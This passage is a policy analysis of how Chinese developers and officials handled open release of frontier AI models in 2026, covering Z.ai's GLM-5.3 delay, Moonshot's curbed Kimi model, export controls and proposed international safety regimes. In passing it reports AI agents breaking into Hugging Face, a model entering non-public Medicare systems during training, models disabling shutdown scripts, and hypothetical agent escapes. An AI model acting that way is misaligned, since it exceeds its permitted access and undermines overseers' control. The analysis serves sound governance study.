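Kimi K3.1 Pro could be the first clear exception. Moonshot announced in October that it had curbed the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but no outside evaluator appears to have published a test of those curbs. The British and American assessments also predate GLM-5.4, Qwen4-Max and MiniMax's M4. AISI and CAISI could check Moonshot's work by giving the new model the same tasks they gave Kimi K3. If the new model does better at ordinary programming but worse at writing exploits, Moonshot has deliberately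 made a more capable model less dangerous. The testers would then need to train the model further on hacking and see how quickly the ability returned, because anyone with the weights can do the same.

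## Whether dangerous models are held back from release

A developer that holds back a finished model loses customers, so a release decision is better evidence of a company's priorities than a safety framework or committee. The decision matters most for open weights, which a developer can't withdraw once they are published. In 2026, two Chinese companies made sacrifices at release because their models had become good at hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Moonshot AI weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it.

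### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would delay releasing the weights while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai had let the model practise in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. But according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

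| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws in source code) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser engine) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in two hours, out of 869 tasks) | 29 | 105 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with the American models at finding flaws but was still well behind at turning them into working attacks. All of its gains came from further training of the base model that Z.ai had used for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had wanted a model that could find flaws, but the training also rewarded exploiting them, so the model improved at both. A developer whose training can produce dangerous skills it didn't aim for needs to test the finished model before publishing anything.

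During the two weeks, vetted security partners evaluated the model. Axios reported that only selected partners had access, in controlled environments, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the model as available through Z.ai's paid coding plans and API. Both accounts could be right if the partners had a version with fewer filters.

Z.ai published the full weights on 28 August. The model card gives results for 16 benchmarks, three of them on hacking, but none on how often the model refuses a harmful request. It does not describe any changes Z.ai made after the partners' tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

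Two weeks also gave software maintainers very little time to make repairs. By the time of the announcement, Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, the oldest dating from 1981, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, which normally gives maintainers time to write a fix. Once the weights were public, attackers could use the same model to find any of those flaws that maintainers had not fixed within the two weeks.

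Z.ai argued in its defence that open models help defenders, and that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. There is good evidence for this argument, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the guardrails on American models got in the way. But the argument better supports giving defenders early access than giving everyone the weights two weeks later.

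Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with free Chinese models, so he had a commercial reason to say this. Z.ai accepted that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which are cheaper to run.

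No published account of the delay appears to mention an order, a test or a review by a Chinese regulator. Officials had discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models with Z.ai in July, and they may have said more in private. In the published accounts, though, Z.ai itself decided to delay the release, chose the testers and decided when the model was ready.

Z.ai treated a smaller model differently. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with the flagship's 753 billion, and many people had already used it under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it. Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence as soon as it confirmed that the model was its own, apparently before the flagship's weights came out. The smaller model may well be too weak at hacking to need a delay, but Z.ai has not published the score that triggers one, so outsiders can't predict how it will treat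 the next model. DeepSeek's December policy on releasing weights is an attempt to settle such questions in advance.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot went further in October by removing material on hacking from the training data and practice environments for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general coding skill. AsiaOne reported that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The company had evidently built the stronger version, or something close to it, and chose not to release it.

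Leaving out training data is generally a stronger precaution than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who wants the missing skills has to supply them. The protection is still limited. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Z.ai had also recently more than doubled a model's ExploitBench score through further training alone. A criminal gang has far less computing power than Z.ai, but a hostile government might not.

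Moonshot's curbs slowed the growth in hacking ability, but the curbed model was still better at hacking than Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI had found could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. K3 remains free to download.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, so it rises as other companies release better models. If American companies release a model next spring that is much better at hacking, Moonshot could publish the weights of one that matches it next summer and still keep to its aim. The rule would stop Moonshot from being the first to make a new kind of attack possible, but it would do little to protect a hospital that was safe only because the best hacking models were closed, monitored and expensive.

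Outsiders could not check any of this at launch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised Moonshot's unusually frank account of its curbs but pointed out that nobody outside the company could test the numbers until it released the weights. Moonshot put them on Hugging Face on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day.

That was 11 days after the launch, the same gap Moonshot left in July between launching Kimi K3 and releasing its weights. A short gap lets a developer sell its model before rivals can host it, so a gap is not in itself a safety measure. Z.ai's celebrated delay was only three days longer, but it differed in the reason Z.ai gave and the partners it brought in.

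### Models that companies close for business reasons

Alibaba kept its best models closed for part of 2026, but apparently not because they were dangerous. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks the most likely reason is commercial, because Alibaba owns a huge cloud service and wants customers to use it. Qwen 3.7 was also closed, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

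The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese press reports of a January dispute at Alibaba, in which the technical team wanted to release model weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Moonshot had a similar split between researchers who liked openness for what it let them build and a marketing team that wanted more income.

On 19 July, two days after Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness" in Shanghai, Alibaba said that Qwen 3.8 would be open. According to The Strategist, Xi's speech was probably the reason. Alibaba also sought to earn money from the open model by taking a share of the revenue of other companies that host it. If The Strategist is right, the state's most visible effect on a release decision in 2026 was to get a stronger model released openly.

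A model closed for business reasons is as hard for criminals to download as one closed for safety, but only while those business reasons last. A Chinese start-up that needs fame, investors and foreign customers has strong motives to publish its models. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when the company is Chinese, so it has to let them run the model themselves. Only Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's curbs clearly ran against the companies' commercial interests, and neither lasted long or cost much.

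### What the government has done about open models

The government has its own reasons to like open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. When a company publishes its weights, developers everywhere can improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it. Chinese ministries, banks and soldiers can run it offline on secret data without depending on a foreign supplier. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) advertised Kimi K3 to foreigners two days after the model appeared.

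By then officials had also begun to discuss limits. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in early July that analysts thought regulation might soon change. The commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to the Jamestown Foundation, officials at those meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. The officials were at least as worried about losing valuable technology as they were about dangerous models spreading.

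Legal scholars have proposed "tiered governance". In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University described one version at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Under his version, developers of ordinary open models would file some paperwork. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and developers would normally keep technology central to national security closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon, or find flaws in computer systems.

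Huang's rule would go further than anything Z.ai or Moonshot has done. Applied literally, it would have stopped the release of GLM-5.3, which found more known flaws than any other model in Z.ai's tests. A workable version would need a threshold, since almost any good coding model can find some flaws. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public, but the idea had not become law.

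The first official measure was a draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of export restrictions, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. It would also bar companies from exporting large models trained on the state's core data, or high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

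Other large models would need permission if they met any one of three conditions listed in 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026): training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both over the size threshold. GLM-5.3, the one model whose own developer had judged it risky enough to delay, is less than half that size, though it might still need permission because of its capability ranking.

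Even a model over these limits can remain open, because the draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. Most AI technology would stay freely exportable, with simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Concordia AI told its readers that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The controls mainly affect companies that sell, license or install unpublished models abroad.

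For limiting catastrophic risk, these exemptions are partly backwards. Exempting APIs makes sense, since a developer can monitor how its customers use them. But a Singapore bank would need a licence for a private copy of an unpublished model, while a criminal could freely download a published one. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) contrasts the proposal to restrict tools for finding flaws with the free availability of a model that is excellent at finding them.

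The ministry said the export controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as malicious software that rewrites itself to attack critical infrastructure. The analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also described them as a way to keep core technologies from leaving China. That is probably the main purpose, since the same draft covers solar panels and cell therapies.

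The new registration requirement could become a real check on open release, because it gives officials a chance to refuse before a model's weights go online. Companies had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day the draft appeared, although the public could comment on it until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad by 22 October. Officials therefore took at most six days over these two companies, which is too short for serious tests of whether a model can help with a pathogen or break into a network.

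### What might make Beijing step in

Webster considers four kinds of event that might persuade Beijing to stop open releases. The threat people mention most often is that dissidents could run an open model on their own machines, strip out its political training and use it to organise against the Party. Webster doubts that this would worry officials much, because dissidents who wanted to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. Users had already made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026, and Beijing responded by encouraging more openness.

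A cyber threat to China itself is more likely to change officials' minds. China's power companies and ministries are as exposed to a free hacking tool as any other country's, and the October draft mentions attacks on critical infrastructure. But officials have watched developers publish Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, each better at hacking than the same company's previous model. Webster suggests officials may not think China is much more exposed than before. They already considered it vulnerable to American hackers, and a less capable attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model.

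An engineer at Z.ai similarly told the Jamestown Foundation that most people lack the computers to use such a model on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the only power that has them, already has better models. This argument underrates small attackers. AISI's simulated network attack cost only $1.19 per attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a criminal can rent the hardware by the hour.

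The attacks seen so far may also have failed to alarm Beijing because of who the victims were. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Chinese officials are unlikely to restrict their own companies to protect Taiwan.

Webster's third possibility is a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, that a model can help someone make a new pathogen or chemical agent. No such public demonstration has yet forced a decision on open release, but there have been warnings. Concordia AI found that some models beat human experts at correcting laboratory procedures, and in September it reported that the Chinese regulator had flagged risks at the intersection of AI and biology. Even a frightening demonstration might not end open release if officials decided that cleaner training data was a sufficient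 safeguard for China.

The last trigger is an accident abroad, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. This was close to the warning that some Chinese experts expected from America. The break-in was public by 26 July, when Tech Policy Press published a podcast about it. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 the next day, a day ahead of schedule. The authorities did take notice, since the official safety framework described similar escapes in September, but they responded with guidance.

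These events show that it takes more than a developer's own warning, a foreign government's test result or a serious break-in by somebody else's AI for Beijing to hold back a model. They can't show that it would tolerate something much worse, because none of them killed anyone or crippled a country. Webster cautions that foreigners who keep asking when Beijing will close its models may be waiting for something that Chinese leaders never intended to do.

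### Whether a ban would come soon enough

Beijing's behaviour in other fields is the best reason to expect it to intervene eventually. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency trading and mining, although China had been the world centre of bitcoin mining. A ChinaTalk reader suggested in a comment that the government's real AI policy might be to "let it rip until the danger becomes concrete" and then intervene forcefully. A government with that policy would not need to publish thresholds in advance, so the lack of them would be weak evidence that it won't intervene.

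The Chinese state can move quickly against an AI company, as it did with Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, according to 南风窗. In April 2026 the state planning agency's investment review office prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

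Officials did all this against a company that had left the country and one of the richest firms in the world. Stopping a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou from uploading a model would be much easier. If officials decided that Moonshot's next model was too dangerous, they would almost certainly prevent its release.

But the ministries can't undo the publication of weights the way they could undo the Manus sale eight months after its announcement, when companies could still return shares and money. In the two weeks they took to open an investigation, thousands of people could download a model, and copies would survive on private machines in dozens of countries. The Decoder reported that AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

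A late ban would still be useful because it would stop the next model, which would probably be more dangerous. How much harm the already published model could do would depend on the type of misuse. Defenders can patch the software flaws it can find, so its value to hackers declines over a year or two. Any useful advice it gives on growing a virus stays useful for much longer, because defenders can't make people immune as quickly as they can patch software.

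Waiting for a disaster before banning release works best if a closed American model causes the first one, because Chinese models usually lag behind American ones, which might give Beijing time to react. If a Chinese model that is already public causes the disaster, a ban would come after copies have spread. Officials might not know that a Chinese model was responsible, since an attacker who runs the weights on private machines leaves no records with the developer.

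Officials could use the registration step introduced in October to act earlier without giving up open release. They could ask each developer for the results of hacking and biology tests before it publishes a frontier model's weights, and have CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory repeat the most important tests. Z.ai and Moonshot have already shown that a company can measure its model's hacking ability and change its plans before the weights go online.

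## What membership in a regime would add

China could require test results before every frontier release without joining an international regime. But foreign governments would have to trust what Chinese officials told them, and China could drop the requirement whenever a rival pulled ahead. A regime could add outside checks, common thresholds, access to models that companies use only internally, shared incident reports and some protection against backsliding. The value of each depends on what China already does and how much of it outsiders can see.

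### Outside checks

Foreigners can already test some Chinese models more freely than American ones because anyone can download the weights. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 without a treaty. But tests of published weights come too late to stop a dangerous release, and they show only how the finished model behaves. Testers can't find out whether earlier versions disabled shutdown scripts or whether the company's own biologists advised against releasing the model.

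A regime's inspectors could check a developer's safety tests and results before the model's weights were released. If DeepSeek reported that its next model gave no useful help with pathogens, an inspector could read the test questions, interview the virologist who wrote them, and repeat a sample of the tests with the model's refusals removed.

There is some Chinese interest in such a step. According to Asia Society, several people at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear sites. Beijing would accept a shared testing standard much more readily than foreign inspectors in a company's offices, but the standard would also reveal much less.

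China has no domestic body that could vouch for an unreleased model in an inspector's place. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill, but Asia Society found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds models, so a company might not want to show it a new one. CAICT's tests are voluntary, and AI Safety in China pointed out that those announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in CAICT's new benchmark.

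### Common thresholds

Inspectors can't say whether a model has failed unless governments agree on what counts as failure. Chinese developers currently set their own limits. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published rules, but either company could rewrite its own before the next launch.

A regime could set one threshold for every developer. For example, members might forbid the release of any model weights that let beginners complete the hardest steps in growing a dangerous virus. A company would lose less by obeying because its competitors would face the same rule.

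In March, Zhou Bowen of TC260 raised a more modest idea, that countries recognise one another's test results. Governments already do this for some ordinary products. Once they agree on a test method and trust each other's laboratories, a company can test an electric kettle in one country and sell it in another without repeating the test. Similarly, a Chinese developer could test a model once for hacking ability, and British officials would accept the score.

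According to Asia Society, one session at the Shanghai conference considered how countries that distrust each other might begin to cooperate. The argument was that they could keep their own laws if they shared test suites and a common vocabulary for incidents. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries.

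Mutual recognition of test results would not settle what score should prevent a model from being published. British and Chinese officials could agree on GLM-5.3's score for hacking and still disagree about whether Z.ai should have published the model. They would also need new tests, because most of the tests Chinese companies now run for registration are of little use to a foreign government worried about pathogens.

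### Models that stay inside the company

China's registration rules exempt models that companies use only internally. The ethics reviews that should cover these models usually take place inside the company, and foreigners can't download the models because they are unreleased. A regime could require developers to report large training runs and let inspectors test the strongest models before staff relied on them.

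OpenAI had an accident of this kind in June 2026. During internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered this internal training and evaluation.

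Foreign governments may have some influence over Chinese training even if China stays outside the regime. In the summer of 2026, Asia Society reported that Chinese developers still trained frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. If a data centre they used were in a member state, the regime could require its operator to report very large training runs.

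That influence is probably shrinking. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but also give them a reason to train on chips in China, where data-centre operators would be outside the regime.

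### Incident reports and the talks with Washington

China and the United States have agreed to build one part of a regime by themselves, a direct line for reporting AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

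By the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to the channel and to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to the choice of participants, who were generalist diplomats and security officials without technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them.

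As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the new channel, which incidents the governments should report or what either side should do after an alert. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at a Beijing laboratory and broke into an American power company. American officials would see an intrusion from China. Chinese officials could call quickly to explain the accident, but this could prevent retaliation only if the Americans believed them. A government that had launched a deliberate attack might make the same call. The explanation would be much easier to believe if the regime's inspectors already knew the laboratory or could examine records it had to keep.

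The US and Chinese governments can warn each other of an incident only if they learn of it first. TC260's emergency guidelines leave out loss of control, so a developer might not report such an accident. A regime could make reporting compulsory and share the reports with every member, including countries such as Australia that would not be on a direct line between Washington and Beijing.

Even with better reporting, governments would still have to decide how to respond. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia suggested that China's central control over infrastructure might help it respond to an AI disaster faster than the United States. In the same article, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither government seemed ready for a real loss of control. Both can be right, because a government that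 has the power to shut down a data centre may not know which one to shut down.

The two governments have kept talking since September but have made few details public. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thought cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that revealed nothing sensitive. Even modest exchanges would be useful if Chinese evaluators learned a better way to test whether models help with pathogens, or if American evaluators learned of a new way that models resist shutdown.

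Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks, but the Chinese account of the meeting contains no mechanism for it and no reference to the dialogue or the incident channel (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day Bessent announced the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

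The dialogue's next round was due in November, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether restraint survives competition

A government that limits its own developers will be tempted to loosen those limits if rivals don't adopt similar ones. China's restraint currently rests on guidance, company policies and officials' discretion, all of which can change without other countries being told. A treaty can require a government to give advance notice of a change, although it can't stop the government from changing its mind. Inspectors could also report a developer that had quietly stopped testing.

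Dario Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" in September to address this problem, and said it would require China's cooperation. If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would fall behind by spending more time on safety tests. But he also wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and maintain export controls on advanced chips.

Beijing saw this as an invitation to stay behind, which helps explain why the foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Su told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it considers AI a core part of its sovereignty.

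The reply is fairly weak evidence that China would refuse every limit, since Amodei's offer came with measures to contain China. The News International reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. The warnings in version 3.0 of TC260's framework support his view. An offer of equal limits for both countries would better test Beijing's attitude.

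Washington shows no sign of proposing a slowdown. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", and wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding that China agreed, according to SCSP. In November, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. As long as each government believes that moving fast keeps it safe, neither has much reason to propose slowing down.

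Some experts in China have suggested a narrower promise that would apply only in an emergency. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report proposing UN-centred procedures to suspend risky experiments and stop using models when countries identified a catastrophic risk. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 experts from China and abroad contributed.

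A state might accept a duty to stop in an emergency more readily than a duty to go slower every year. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so *AI Safety in China* concluded that experts were leading the discussion and that China's top leaders were not yet involved.

### How strong a real regime would be

Comparing China's actual practice with an ideal regime would be unfair, because governments might agree only on a weak one that would change little for its members. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no legally binding way to verify that its members comply. The Chinese scholar Xiao Xi discussed this weakness in an essay summarised by AI Safety in China. If an AI treaty had the same weakness, China could sign it and carry on much as before.

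The United States would also have to change its practice to join a strong regime. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI can't block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but doesn't require, developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days' access before launch. The classified tests focus mainly on hacking.

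CAISI's position has been insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, according to Asia Society. CAISI was publishing again by July, when its assessments of Chinese models appeared.

American practice is stronger in some respects. Since April 2024, the national laboratories responsible for the country's nuclear weapons have tested, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The Commerce Department has also invoked export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Beijing found legal means to undo the sale of Manus. Both governments can therefore act firmly on a particular case without a general rule for frontier models.

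Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who know how to test frontier models mostly can't stop a release, while the officials who can stop one lack that knowledge. A regime could narrow the gap if it required each member to have one body with both the expertise and the authority. If it only copied current American practice, it would ask Chinese developers for a voluntary preview and a hacking test, similar to what Z.ai already did on its own with GLM-5.3.

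Even a regime that weak may not come soon. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Under the Trump administration, other countries might have to start a regime without either of the two leading AI powers.

### China's own international organisation

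Meanwhile, China has founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. The reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Its purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI. At the launch, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from those countries.

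The organisation does not yet perform any of a regime's main functions. The Jamestown Foundation says the organisation mainly offers access to AI models, and compares it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which Beijing offered development finance a decade earlier. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for Asia Society, suspects that Beijing wants to set standards before the United Nations can, although the organisation's programme is close to the UN's plans for poorer countries.

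China's free AI models could make a regime without China harder to build. If Indonesia ran its hospitals and tax offices on them, it would have good reason not to join a regime that restricted those models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

Graylin recommends that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation standards. This would require little and might give their experts regular contact with Chinese testers, but it would not give them access to an unreleased Chinese model.

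### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate the argument. Suppose the catastrophic risk from Chinese developers would be 100 without any safety measures. Domestic practice removes a share *d* of that risk, and membership in a regime then removes a share *r* of the rest. Membership therefore reduces the risk by 100(1 − *d*)*r*.

| Situation | *d* | *r* | Risk before membership | Value of membership | Risk after membership |
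|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak domestic practice, fixed regime | 0.1 | 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Strong domestic practice, same regime | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak institutions that hamper the regime | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Better institutions that help the regime | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

In the first two rows, better domestic practice does work the regime would have done, so the value of membership falls from 45 to 20. In the last two rows, better institutions leave less risk to remove but also make the regime more effective, and the value of membership rises from 18 to 36. Better institutions could have this effect because inspectors need Chinese colleagues who can get access to a model, understand the tests and act on the results.

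The second effect outweighs the first only if it is fairly large. When *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the remaining risk falls by a third, so *r* must rise by more than half for membership to become more valuable. In the table, *r* triples. It would have much less room to rise if the regime already worked well with weak Chinese institutions.

The dispute over exclusion is partly about which of these cases is closer to the truth. People who see China's safeguards as a substantial check will tend to expect the first, while those who see them as real but immature have more reason to expect the second. The answer may also differ between the regime's functions. If Beijing already required a good test of models' hacking ability before every open release, a treaty requiring the same test would add little. But an incident channel becomes more useful once Chinese developers have to report accidents to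 their own regulator.

Exclusion might also change *d*. If it weakened the Chinese officials and researchers who argue for caution, and *d* fell from 0.4 to 0.3 while China stayed outside, the risk would be 70 instead of 60. If membership would have brought the risk down to 24, as in the last row, exclusion would add 46 points of risk instead of 36. Exclusion could also raise *d*, if Beijing tightened its rules to prove that it needed no foreign supervision.

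The formula also leaves out developers in other countries. Members might have to weaken the regime's rules to persuade China to join, which could increase the risk from American and European companies. But China's membership would help meet the condition that Anthropic and OpenAI have set for a pause.
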